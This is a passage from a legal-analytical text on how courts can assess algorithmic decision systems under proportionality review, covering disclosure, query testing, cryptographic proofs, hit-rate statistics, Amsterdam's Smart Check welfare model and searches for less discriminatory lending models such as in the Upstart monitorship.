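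Inspection by the judge alone works best as a first step in deciding what to disclose to the claimant. In *Tweed*, the House of Lords wanted the judge to read the disputed documents first and then decide whether the claimant should see them. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to trade secrets in case C-203/22. A judge can check whether a list of indicators includes nationality, but can do very little alone with a file of ten million numbers, and the claimant is not there to say what is missing.

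### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Two American cases show how much a court's decision can depend on whether anyone outside the developer can check a score. Both were decided on due process grounds rather than proportionality.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a sentence for which the judge had referred to a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the developer kept the weights secret. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the sentence also had other grounds. It did require future reports to carry warnings, including that the developer does not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors. However, checking the inputs would not reveal a faulty calculation, which can produce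 a wrong score even from correct answers.

The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers over low scores. The company behind the model treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district did not verify the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher could get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

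The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. There was no trial, so the case is weaker authority than *Loomis*. But the judge reasoned that the company could keep its secrets and the district might have to stop using the scores. The same remedy is available in proportionality review, where a court that cannot examine a model can bar the agency from relying on it without forcing the supplier to publish it.

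### Whether access wins cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) looks for a wider pattern in 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The disputes cover employment, housing, credit and insurance, healthcare, policing, public benefits and online platforms, so many do not involve a public body.

Stewart coded access as full if the challengers obtained inputs, outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Access was partial if they had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data, and absent if the system stayed opaque throughout. Success meant a judgment or injunction for the challenger, a formal regulatory finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. With 48 unfinished cases left out, challengers with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), and those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). In that case,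 California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry, and evidence about the system played no part.

These figures do not show that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants who obtain the data and find nothing wrong may drop out before a ruling. Defendants often settle once damaging documents emerge. A judge may also order disclosure because a case is strong, and later rule for the claimant for the same reason.

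The coding also has problems. Where access was unclear, Stewart coded it as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as absent if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims tend to have better cases, so this rule helps to create the pattern. Stewart also did all the coding alone. Stewart re-coded 50 cases two weeks later and coded access the same way in 47, which shows consistency, but a second coder might still have disagreed.

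Eleven cases is also a very small sample, and the count is inconsistent. The case list at the end of the paper contains 14 finished cases without access, including three that the main text describes as losses despite access. Five of the 14 failed because of arbitration clauses or because a regulator took no action, so better evidence about the model might not have helped. The list also classifies SyRI as a case with full access, although the Dutch state lost partly because it withheld the model.

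Among challengers with access, the organisation's explanation made little difference to the success rate, which bears on what a court should ask for. The rate was between 92% and 94% whether the explanation was detailed, vague or absent. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. Four cases are weak evidence, but the result fits the Houston case, where the teachers had no means of checking the calculation.

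### Testing a model without opening it

To avoid the dispute over secrets, Stewart proposes letting the affected person test the model directly by submitting altered versions of her own case. She sees how the score changes but not the model's settings. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen with a threshold of 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She now has evidence that the model responds to signs of age, and the employer has to explain why.

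The right to query a model would apply before anyone sues, with a limit of 50 queries per decision so that people cannot map the whole model. The organisation would have to run the queries on the version that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, a presumption would favour the challenger. For fraud detection, Stewart would require people to send queries through licensed representatives, because fraudsters could also use direct access. This exception would cover many of the models that welfare agencies use.

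A query proves that one version of the model gives one output for one input. A pair of queries shows that a change matters for this person, but not how often the same thing happens to others, so it best suits a challenge to a single decision. An expert would need thousands of queries on real cases to say much about suitability or balancing. Finding no effect in 50 attempts proves little, because a model may react only to a combination of inputs that nobody tried. Changing an input may also create an unusual case, such as an applicant who graduated in 2011 with 25 years of experience, and the model may be reacting to the mismatch.

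An organisation could also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a better-behaved model, as carmakers once programmed engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Stewart would counter this with unannounced audits, mandatory logs and penalties.

### Proving which model ran

A more direct check uses cryptography. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes that an agency use it to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

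When officials approve a model, the agency computes a *commitment*, a short string derived from the model's settings and a secret random number, and publishes it or lodges it with a court. The string does not reveal the settings, and the agency cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the points in a simple points table and check each guess against the string.

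When the agency scores someone, it also generates a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file showing that the committed settings produce the stated score from a stated input. The file reveals nothing else about the settings. The claimant's expert checks the file with a program, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. The fingerprint of a frozen model file allows a similar check, but the expert has to see the model file. If an agency attached a proof to every answer in a query test, it could not secretly switch models for the test.

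Generating a proof takes far more computing than producing the score. The extra computing hardly matters for a points table or a small decision tree, but it can be expensive for a large neural network. The proof covers only the calculation written into it, so that calculation should include the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs.

A valid proof also does not show that the model is accurate, that it treats groups fairly or that an official followed its score. An agency can extend the method to prove that the committed model reached a certain hit rate on a committed set of test cases, but the value of that result depends on the quality of those cases. If the agency entered the wrong income for the claimant, it can still prove with near certainty that the committed model calculated the resulting incorrect score.

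## Suitability and the evidence that a model serves its aim

Suitability depends on evidence that the model finds the people the law targets. To get that evidence, someone has to check a number of flagged people, count how many have the property the law targets, and compare the result with what another selection method would have found. Reading the model's code can't provide this evidence, and an agency may lack it even if it can prove exactly which model scored a claimant.

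### Measuring a model against chance

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 people and overpays 2,000 of them. Its model flags 5,000 people for a check, and 600 of those turn out to be overpaid.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Paid correctly | 4,400 | 93,600 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is 12% (600 of the 5,000 people flagged), the recall is 30% (600 of the 2,000 people overpaid) and the false positive rate is about 4.5% (4,400 of the 98,000 people not overpaid). If the agency checked 5,000 people at random, it would find about 100 overpaid people, so the model finds six times as many, even though 88% of its flags are wrong.

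Comparing the model with random selection shows how much the model adds to the checks themselves. Of the 600 people the agency may say its system caught, about 100 would have been found by checking 5,000 recipients at random. The model accounts for the other 500. If the claimant objects to the profiling of all 100,000 recipients, those 500 are the benefit that has to justify it.

A court may also want to know how well the agency did before it had a model. If caseworkers used to pick 5,000 files a year with a hit rate of 11%, they found 550 overpaid people a year, and the model has raised that number by 50.

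Agencies rarely check everyone they flag, so the hit rate is usually an estimate. Suppose inspectors check 200 flagged people, drawn at random, and find that 24 are overpaid. That is 12% again, but a different 200 would have given a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the hit rate and n is the number of people checked. Here the margin is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true hit rate is plausibly between 7.5% and 16.5%. That is enough to show that the model does better than random selection at 2%, but not that it does better than the caseworkers at 11%. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 1,000 checks.

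The 2% is usually an estimate too. If it comes from a random sample of 1,000 recipients in which inspectors found 20 overpaid, the claim that the model is six times better than chance has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3.4 to 10.6 times.

These formulas hold only if the agency drew the 200 people at random from everyone it flagged. If inspectors start with the highest scores, the hit rate will look better than it is for the full 5,000. Recall is harder to estimate. Only about 1.5% of the people the model did not flag are overpaid in this example, so checking 200 of them would turn up about three, too few for a reliable figure. An inspector who knows which files the model flagged may examine those more closely, so the agency should mix the two groups and hide the scores.

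### How good figures can mislead

A model can be good at finding something other than what the law targets. Suppose the law in the example targets deliberate fraud, and half of the 2,000 overpaid people committed fraud while the rest made honest mistakes. If only 150 of the model's 600 correct flags are fraudsters, its hit rate for fraud is 3%. Random selection would have a hit rate of 1%, so the model is three times as good as chance at finding fraud, rather than six times. If the law aims at correct payment in general, the original figures stand. A reader can detect a mismatch by comparing the definition of the target variable in the technical file with the purpose stated in the statute. Phrases such as "amount recovered" or "case referred" in the definition are a warning sign, as is a long list of successful flags that ended in a corrected form and no penalty.

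Another problem arises when inspectors check some places more than others. Imagine that the 100,000 recipients live in two equal districts, North and South, each with 1,000 overpaid people. Inspectors have checked 4,000 people in North and 1,000 in South, and found 80 and 20 overpaid. If the developers treat everyone else as correctly paid, their data will show four times as much overpayment in North, although the districts are identical. The model will rank people in North higher, and a test against the same data will score that ranking as correct. If the agency then sends even more inspectors to North, next year's records will show a larger gap.

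Developers can avoid this mistake by training only on people whom inspectors checked, but officials usually chose those people because they already looked suspicious, so the results may not apply to anyone else. To detect either problem, an expert needs to know how many people have a verified outcome, how officials chose them, and what share were overpaid. The best remedy is to check some people at random, as the French family-benefits fund has done, so that earlier suspicions do not affect who is checked.

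Testing a model on the cases it learned from is a more basic error. A large enough decision tree can classify every past case correctly by giving each its own branch, without learning anything useful about the next applicant. Developers therefore set some cases aside for testing. The separation can still fail if one household appears in both sets, or if an input contains information that officials added after the investigation, such as a repayment plan. The test is also weaker if developers try forty versions on the same test cases and report the best, because some of its advantage will be luck. A test report should identify the cases in each set and the date of the split, in enough detail for an outside expert to repeat the split. The expert should also ask how many versions the developers tried.

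Even a sound test goes out of date, a problem statisticians call drift. If parliament raises the limit on savings, a model trained under the old limit will go on flagging people whose savings fall between the old and new limits, although they are no longer overpaid. A court can tell from the dates of the test data and of any changes in the law whether this could have happened, and can then check the monthly hit rates to see if it did.

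Laboratory results may also fail to hold in practice because developers often test on data in which the property is far more common than in real life. If the model from the example, with its recall of 30% and false positive rate of 4.5%, is tested on 1,000 people of whom 500 are overpaid, it will correctly flag 150 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 500, for a hit rate of 87%. The same model in use has a hit rate of 12%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 87%, and the one number a judge needs to see why it is misleading is the share of overpaid people in the test data.

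### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Several of these problems appeared together in Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for closer review. The city was unusually open. It gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, and it ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data because privacy law prevented it from sharing that data.

*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the aims as preventing people from receiving benefits they are not entitled to and falling into debt, sparing entitled applicants needless investigations, and keeping welfare affordable. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its audit, internal documents set the more measurable goal of investigating fewer applicants and rejecting a higher share of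 those investigated. An investigation could mean a request for bank statements, a summons to a meeting or a home visit.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to let people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

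The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is a caseworker's judgement rather than a finding that someone broke the rules. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively. More than half of the training cases had this label, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

Figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model show this effect. Among Dutch applicants, about 60% of the model's flags were correct, but the other published rates imply that random selection would have been right about 47% of the time, because about 47% of all Dutch applicants in the data were investigation-worthy. For applicants without Dutch nationality, the corresponding figures are 67% and 60%. The model's flags were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to be correct as random picks for Dutch applicants,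 and 1.1 times as likely for applicants without Dutch nationality.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to estimate a hit rate without harming anyone, but it provides little information about the cases a model misses. In this test, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly selected, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were instead biased towards wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals.

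The developers responded by giving less weight in training to investigation-worthy applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the opposite for applications that were not investigation-worthy. In tests of the new version, most of the difference by nationality was gone. Internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

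The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or about 26%, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling that draws on the city's final evaluation. Staff then went through a checklist for each flagged application and decided whether to pass it on for investigation.

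Accounts of how well this worked conflict. The city concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reported that the model "appeared to perform better" and produced fewer false positives. But Lighthouse Reports, using the city's own results, found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding an investigation-worthy application barely changed.

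Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as effective. A model that flags more people at the same hit rate will find more cases, which an official could call an improvement. It will also put more people through needless investigations, which defeats one of the city's aims. The city's claim of fewer false positives makes sense only if it meant that a slightly smaller share of the flags were wrong, not that fewer people were wrongly flagged.

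The pilot's design made it hard to tell whether the model improved on the old screening. According to the journalists' technical account, the model fully replaced that screening, so the city had no parallel results to compare it with, although the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The staff who checked the flags could not provide an independent comparison, because their checklist had them judge whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem, which showed them what the model had relied on. The sample was also too small to detect a small improvement. If about half of the 408 flags were correct, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The city could have had caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the scores, then investigated everyone whom either method selected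 and a random sample of the rest.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which would be consistent with training data that contained so many cases worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have been easy and would have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would also have missed more cases.

The choice of target also matters. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, objected to the project in 2022 as disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if the model had flagged all of them, at least 88% of the 408 applications it flagged would not have been fraudulent. This would badly weaken a defence of Smart Check based on fighting fraud, but it does not make Smart Check unsuitable, because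 the city also wanted to catch honest mistakes before they led to debts.

In the pilot the earlier pattern reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, officially because the city could not exclude unintended discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much was acceptable. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city, had argued more broadly that month that the city had not shown the model was useful or necessary enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

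The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it can identify applications worth investigating better than a member of staff can. A judge reading this claim would need to know that it describes what the city expected from the pilot, not the pilot's results.

### Whether weak models pass anyway

A government lawyer could argue that the law doesn't require most of this. Courts usually ask only whether a measure contributes something to its aim, and they demanded little proof of that in the SyRI judgment and the passenger-records ruling. Smart Check would almost certainly have met that standard, and so would a model that is 10% better than chance.

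This is largely right as a description of the case law, and a claimant who relies only on a poor hit rate will usually lose at this step. But suitability still excludes some models. A model that does no better than random selection contributes nothing to the law's aim, even if the checks that follow it recover a lot of money. A model that predicts something unrelated to that aim should also fail, as the drug-trafficking presumption did in *Oakes*.

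A court also has good reason to expect more evidence as time passes. Before launch, an agency can offer only forecasts and test results. After three years of use, it has had thousands of chances to count the model's hits. If it still cannot produce a hit rate and a comparator, the judge may reasonably infer that it never measured the results or that they were unfavourable. The Hague court did not go that far, and excused the state from proving results even though SyRI projects had already taken place. But Canadian courts expect scientific evidence where it is available, and British courts consider the evidence that exists at the hearing, so a challenger could make this argument in either country.

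Because the standard is low, the dispute mostly moves to the later steps, where the size of the model's contribution matters. The model that is 10% better than chance finds 110 overpaid people among the 5,000 it flags, where random selection would find 100. The agency could find as many by checking 5,500 people at random, without profiling anyone. To match the 600 found by the model in the worked example, it would have to check 30,000 at random. Both models are suitable, but only the second gives the agency a substantial answer when the claimant proposes random checks as a less intrusive alternative. The court must still decide, in balancing, whether finding the extra 500 people justifies profiling all 100,000 and wrongly flagging 4,400.

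## Necessity and the search for a less intrusive alternative

At the necessity step, the court considers whether the public body could have achieved its aim about as well while intruding less on people's rights. To decide this, the judge needs evidence about measures the public body did not adopt, and someone has to produce it by building and testing them. Even a perfect explanation of the model in use does not provide that evidence. If an expert shows exactly how a model turns 60 facts about a household into a risk score, the judge still does not know how many cases a model using only 12 of those facts would have found. A large weight on one variable also does not prove that the public body needs it, because a model retrained without it may pick up the same information from the others.

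### Stating the search

Let M be the model in use and A any other measure. Let E stand for effectiveness, such as the number of overpaid people found in a year, and I for intrusion. A is a less intrusive alternative if the agency could lawfully and practically use it and

I(A) < I(M) and E(A) ≥ E(M) − t.

The tolerance, t, is the loss of effectiveness that the court will accept while still regarding the aim as achieved. If t is zero, the alternative has to be as effective as the model. The Canadian wording of the test suggests a larger t than the British wording, but neither specifies its value.

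The court has the final say on t, but the organisation that owns the model usually sets it first. The best evidence of how this works comes from American banks, which have spent decades looking for lending models that disadvantage minorities less. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. They found that the business side of the firm generally decided how much accuracy to give up, and almost always did so ad hoc. One interviewee said that modellers would often call a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy measure meaningful. Another asked why lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but won't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

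A judge could ask a public body how large a drop in performance it already accepts. An agency that lets its hit rate fall from 12% to 11.4% before it retrains its model will struggle to argue that losing 0.3 points by switching to a less intrusive alternative would defeat its aim.

Intrusion is harder to measure than effectiveness. It could mean the number of people checked, the number of people profiled, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the severity of each check, or how unevenly the checks fall on different groups. An alternative that improves on one of these and is no worse on the rest is clearly less intrusive. Many alternatives are better in some respects and worse in others, such as a model that uses less data but wrongly flags more people. The judge then has to decide which intrusion is worse, and that is already a form of balancing.

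### Where alternatives come from

The search is worth attempting because of *model multiplicity*, which means that many different models can perform about equally well on the same task. Two models might each find 600 overpaid people, with only 450 in common. They can also differ in how many variables they use or how often they flag each group. Some of this variation arises because training usually involves random choices, such as which past cases the model learns from. An agency that adopts the first model to pass its tests has therefore chosen one of many without examining the others.

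The simplest way to search for a less intrusive model is to drop inputs. Most of the lenders' staff who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes a single variable, retrains the model and measures the change. This can mislead when variables overlap. If a benefits model uses both rent and postcode, removing either may not affect performance because the other carries much of the same information, but removing both may reduce it a lot. An expert also has to test combinations of variables to find out whether 12 would work as well as 60, because drop-one analysis cannot show this.

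An expert can also try a simpler kind of model, such as a short points table in place of a neural network, or raise the threshold so that the agency checks fewer people. Changing the threshold requires no new training, but it always risks missing some cases. A more ambitious method is to retrain the model to find as many cases as possible under a constraint, such as using no more than 12 variables or keeping the difference in flag rates between two groups below a set limit. A few of the lenders interviewed trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

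Every candidate needs to be tested on the same cases with the same number of checks, but the agency's records may not allow this. Suppose a new model flags 5,000 people, and inspectors have already checked 4,000 of them because the old model flagged them too. Nobody knows whether the other 1,000 were overpaid. If the agency counts them as correctly paid, the new model will look worse than it is. The agency can fix this by checking a random sample of the 1,000.

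Some alternatives don't use a model. The agency could check recipients at random, which profiles nobody. It could also prevent errors by reminding recipients to report changes in income. Suppose half of the agency's 2,000 overpaid recipients made honest mistakes, and a reminder would prevent 60% of those mistakes. It would stop 600 overpayments, as many as the model finds, without flagging anyone. To test whether the reminder works, the agency could send it to a randomly chosen half of recipients and then check a random sample from each half.

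Prevention would not replace a model aimed at deliberate fraud, since fraudsters would ignore the reminder. It may also involve data sharing, for instance if the agency fills in people's earnings from tax records. But prevention can still weaken the argument for a model, because it leaves fewer cases to find.

### A difference of fifteen cases

Suppose the agency's 60-variable model finds 600 overpaid people in 5,000 checks, and an expert builds a 12-variable model that would find 585. The hit rates are 12% and 11.7%. If the two sets of checks were independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

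√(0.12 × 0.88/5,000 + 0.117 × 0.883/5,000) ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65 percentage points. The gap of 0.3 points is less than half of that. The 95% range runs from the smaller model finding 48 more cases to its finding 78 fewer.

A test that detects no difference between two models does not prove that they are equally good, although the claimant will say that these models are indistinguishable. If inspectors had made only 200 checks for each model, hit rates of 12% and 8% would be statistically indistinguishable, even though the second model finds a third fewer cases. A party who wants to find no difference can run a small test. It is better to ask whether the whole 95% range lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, or 30 cases, it does not, because the range includes a shortfall of 78.

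The assumption of independent samples is also usually wrong, because both models choose from the same recipients and will flag many of the same people. Those people add equally to both totals, so any difference between the totals comes from people whom only one model flags.

| | Independent samples | 4,000 people on both lists | 4,800 people on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid people found only by the 60-variable model | 600 | 100 | 25 |
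| Overpaid people found only by the 12-variable model | 585 | 85 | 10 |
| Standard error of the difference | 32 cases | 13 cases | 6 cases |
| 95% range for the smaller model's result | 48 more to 78 fewer | 10 more to 40 fewer | 4 to 26 fewer |

When the lists share 4,800 people, the smaller model is clearly worse, but its shortfall is clearly below 30 cases. Whether the models are "equally effective" then depends on how large a shortfall the judge will tolerate, which more statistics cannot settle. The agency wins if the tolerance is zero, and the claimant wins if it is 5%, or 30 cases, provided the smaller model is otherwise no more intrusive. If the tolerance is 2%, or 12 cases, the evidence is inconclusive and the result may depend on who has the burden of proof.

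The agency could also make up for the 15 missing cases by running extra checks. At a hit rate of 11.7%, this would take about 130 checks, and probably somewhat more because the next people on the list have lower scores. The court would then compare those extra checks with the use of 48 additional variables about 100,000 people.

### Research on less discriminatory algorithms

Most research on the search for less intrusive alternatives comes from American discrimination law. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate. The claimant shows that a model disadvantages a protected group, the defendant shows that it serves a legitimate need, and the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the need with less disparity. This comparison resembles the necessity step, but intrusion is usually measured more narrowly, by the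 gap between groups' selection rates, and the claimant normally has to prove that the alternative exists.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that because of multiplicity, an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists. It also argues that calling a model "necessary" makes little sense if its owner could have found a better one with reasonable effort.

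Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a claimant with access to the data can almost always construct a model that looks better on that data. Their extreme example is a rule that approves exactly those people who repaid in the lender's old data, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for deciding on anyone else. A flexible neural network can do something similar by memorising cases. Testing on separate cases would normally expose this, but Laufer and colleagues say that no unseen cases are left once a dispute reaches court. They conclude that a judge has to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future cases, and should be more suspicious of a complex model than of a simple one.

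For a system still in use, a court could reduce this problem by having its expert test both models on the next three months of cases, which neither side has seen.

Two models may look identical before launch, and only later data may show that the one the lender rejected has the smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think such data is a poor basis for blaming the lender but useful for deciding what it should do next. A British court that judges proportionality at the date of the hearing has good reason to consider that data.

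Defendants may argue that reducing disparity inevitably costs accuracy. Laufer and colleagues show when that is mathematically true. They define a model's utility as the share of good payers it approves minus λ times the share of bad payers it approves, where λ reflects how costly a bad loan is. Some rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

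U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad payers, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good payers in each group. Group 1 has the higher share. With 1,000 applicants in two equal groups, 80% good payers in one and 70% in the other, and λ set to 1, the threshold is about 0.93. A lender that approves 90% of good payers and 20% of bad ones has a utility of 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the supposed trade-off does not yet apply.

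This result shows that a better rule can exist, but it does not provide one, because the calculation uses information about who will repay that no real model has.

Another defence is that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they also show that a lender with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to that model as it likes. In an experiment on the widely used Adult dataset, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples and picked the version with the least disparity. On average, disparity on unseen data fell as they trained more versions, with no loss of utility.

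An agency also needs to know when it can stop searching for a less intrusive alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The developer states in advance what it costs to train another model and what a given reduction in disparity is worth. After each retraining, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from one more attempt, and the developer stops when even that gain would not justify the cost. The limit holds with high probability, so the developer can show it to a court as evidence that the search was sufficient.

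In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. An agency that trained one model and stopped would therefore find it hard to argue that training more would have cost too much. But the guarantee covers only the training procedure that the developer repeated, so retraining a 60-variable model a million times would provide no information about a 12-variable one.

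Some better-performing models are unlawful. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men less profitable than loans to women. Adding race and gender to the risk model could correct the errors behind these differences, but American fair lending law forbids it. An expert who proposes an alternative model therefore has to check that its inputs are lawful, as well as how it performs.

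The legal pressure behind these searches is weakening in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main fair lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Two organisations sued over the bureau's rule in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Mortgage lenders are challenging a New Jersey rule that covers disparate impact (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

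This could reduce the evidence available. Lenders told Black and colleagues that they searched for alternatives and documented the results mainly because they expected regulators to examine them, and that they worried less about private lawsuits.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an American company whose model uses applicants' education, among other factors, to help banks approve and price consumer loans. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about discrimination. The three agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor with access to the model and its data, so the dispute produced an unusually detailed public record of a search for alternatives.

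In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. It then used optimisation software to build models with many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and different training settings, and measured each model's disparity and prediction error.

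The monitor had to decide how much extra error was acceptable in an alternative model. Upstart's error score varied with the data used to test the model, and the standard error of its average was 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative whose average was no more than 10 points worse should count as serving the business equally well. The report compares two candidate alternatives in detail.

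| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error compared with Upstart's model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Relative approval rate for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, reaching at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's assessment | Probably a viable alternative | Outside the tolerance |

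The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model predicts repayment perfectly, which the monitor knew was false. When the monitor compared only how well the models predicted defaults, Model 2 performed essentially as well as Upstart's.

The monitor also tested whether small differences in error persist over time. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that such differences may not matter in practice, but only weakly, because the monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to choose which variables to remove.

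Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor did not recommend adopting Model 2. A court could face the same problem if an agency replaces its model during a lawsuit, and might need the expert to repeat the search on the new version.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but the parties never agreed on the tolerance. According to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart preferred to run both models on the same test data and measure the difference directly. Upstart said its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible because investors are highly sensitive to risk. A statement on its website says the company believed the monitor's proposal would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The monitor replied that the model already in use usually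 scores better because its developers optimised it for that score. If alternatives have to match it exactly, lenders will rarely or never adopt one.

Upstart was right that a paired comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is worse, for the same reason that the overlap between the two lists matters in the benefits example. The monitor was right to ask whether the difference is large enough to matter, which a paired comparison cannot show. But it used a standard error to decide, and a standard error is a poor measure of importance because it shrinks as the number of tests grows. The monitor calculated that Upstart's practice of using at least 15 test results would reduce the tolerance from 10 points to about 5, which Model 2 would only just meet. A court would do better to set the tolerance in cases or money before anyone sees the results, and then use a paired comparison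 to check whether the alternative stays within it.

### Whether an opaque model is ever necessary

A claimant could argue that an opaque model fails the necessity step whenever an interpretable one performs as well. On this argument, opacity is part of the intrusion if people cannot understand or contest a score, so the interpretable model is always the less intrusive means.

The case law gives this some support. The court in The Hague counted the secrecy of SyRI's model against the state, and the Court of Justice of the European Union linked unintelligible programs to the loss of an effective remedy. Multiplicity also makes it plausible that an interpretable alternative exists, since models with similar accuracy can differ in how easy they are to understand. Laufer and colleagues note that simple models tend to perform better on new data, so when two models are equally accurate on past cases,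 there is reason to favour the simpler one.

Opacity also makes a model harder to test for discrimination. Relman Colfax could check whether individual variables in Upstart's model were proxies for race, sex or age, but not whether the combinations of variables that the model forms internally were. A combination might be a proxy even if no single variable in it is.

The weak point is the word "whenever", because whether an interpretable model performs as well is a factual question about each task. Laufer and colleagues say that comparisons between different kinds of model have to proceed case by case. Someone has to make a serious attempt to build an interpretable model, because a careless attempt will make the opaque model look necessary.

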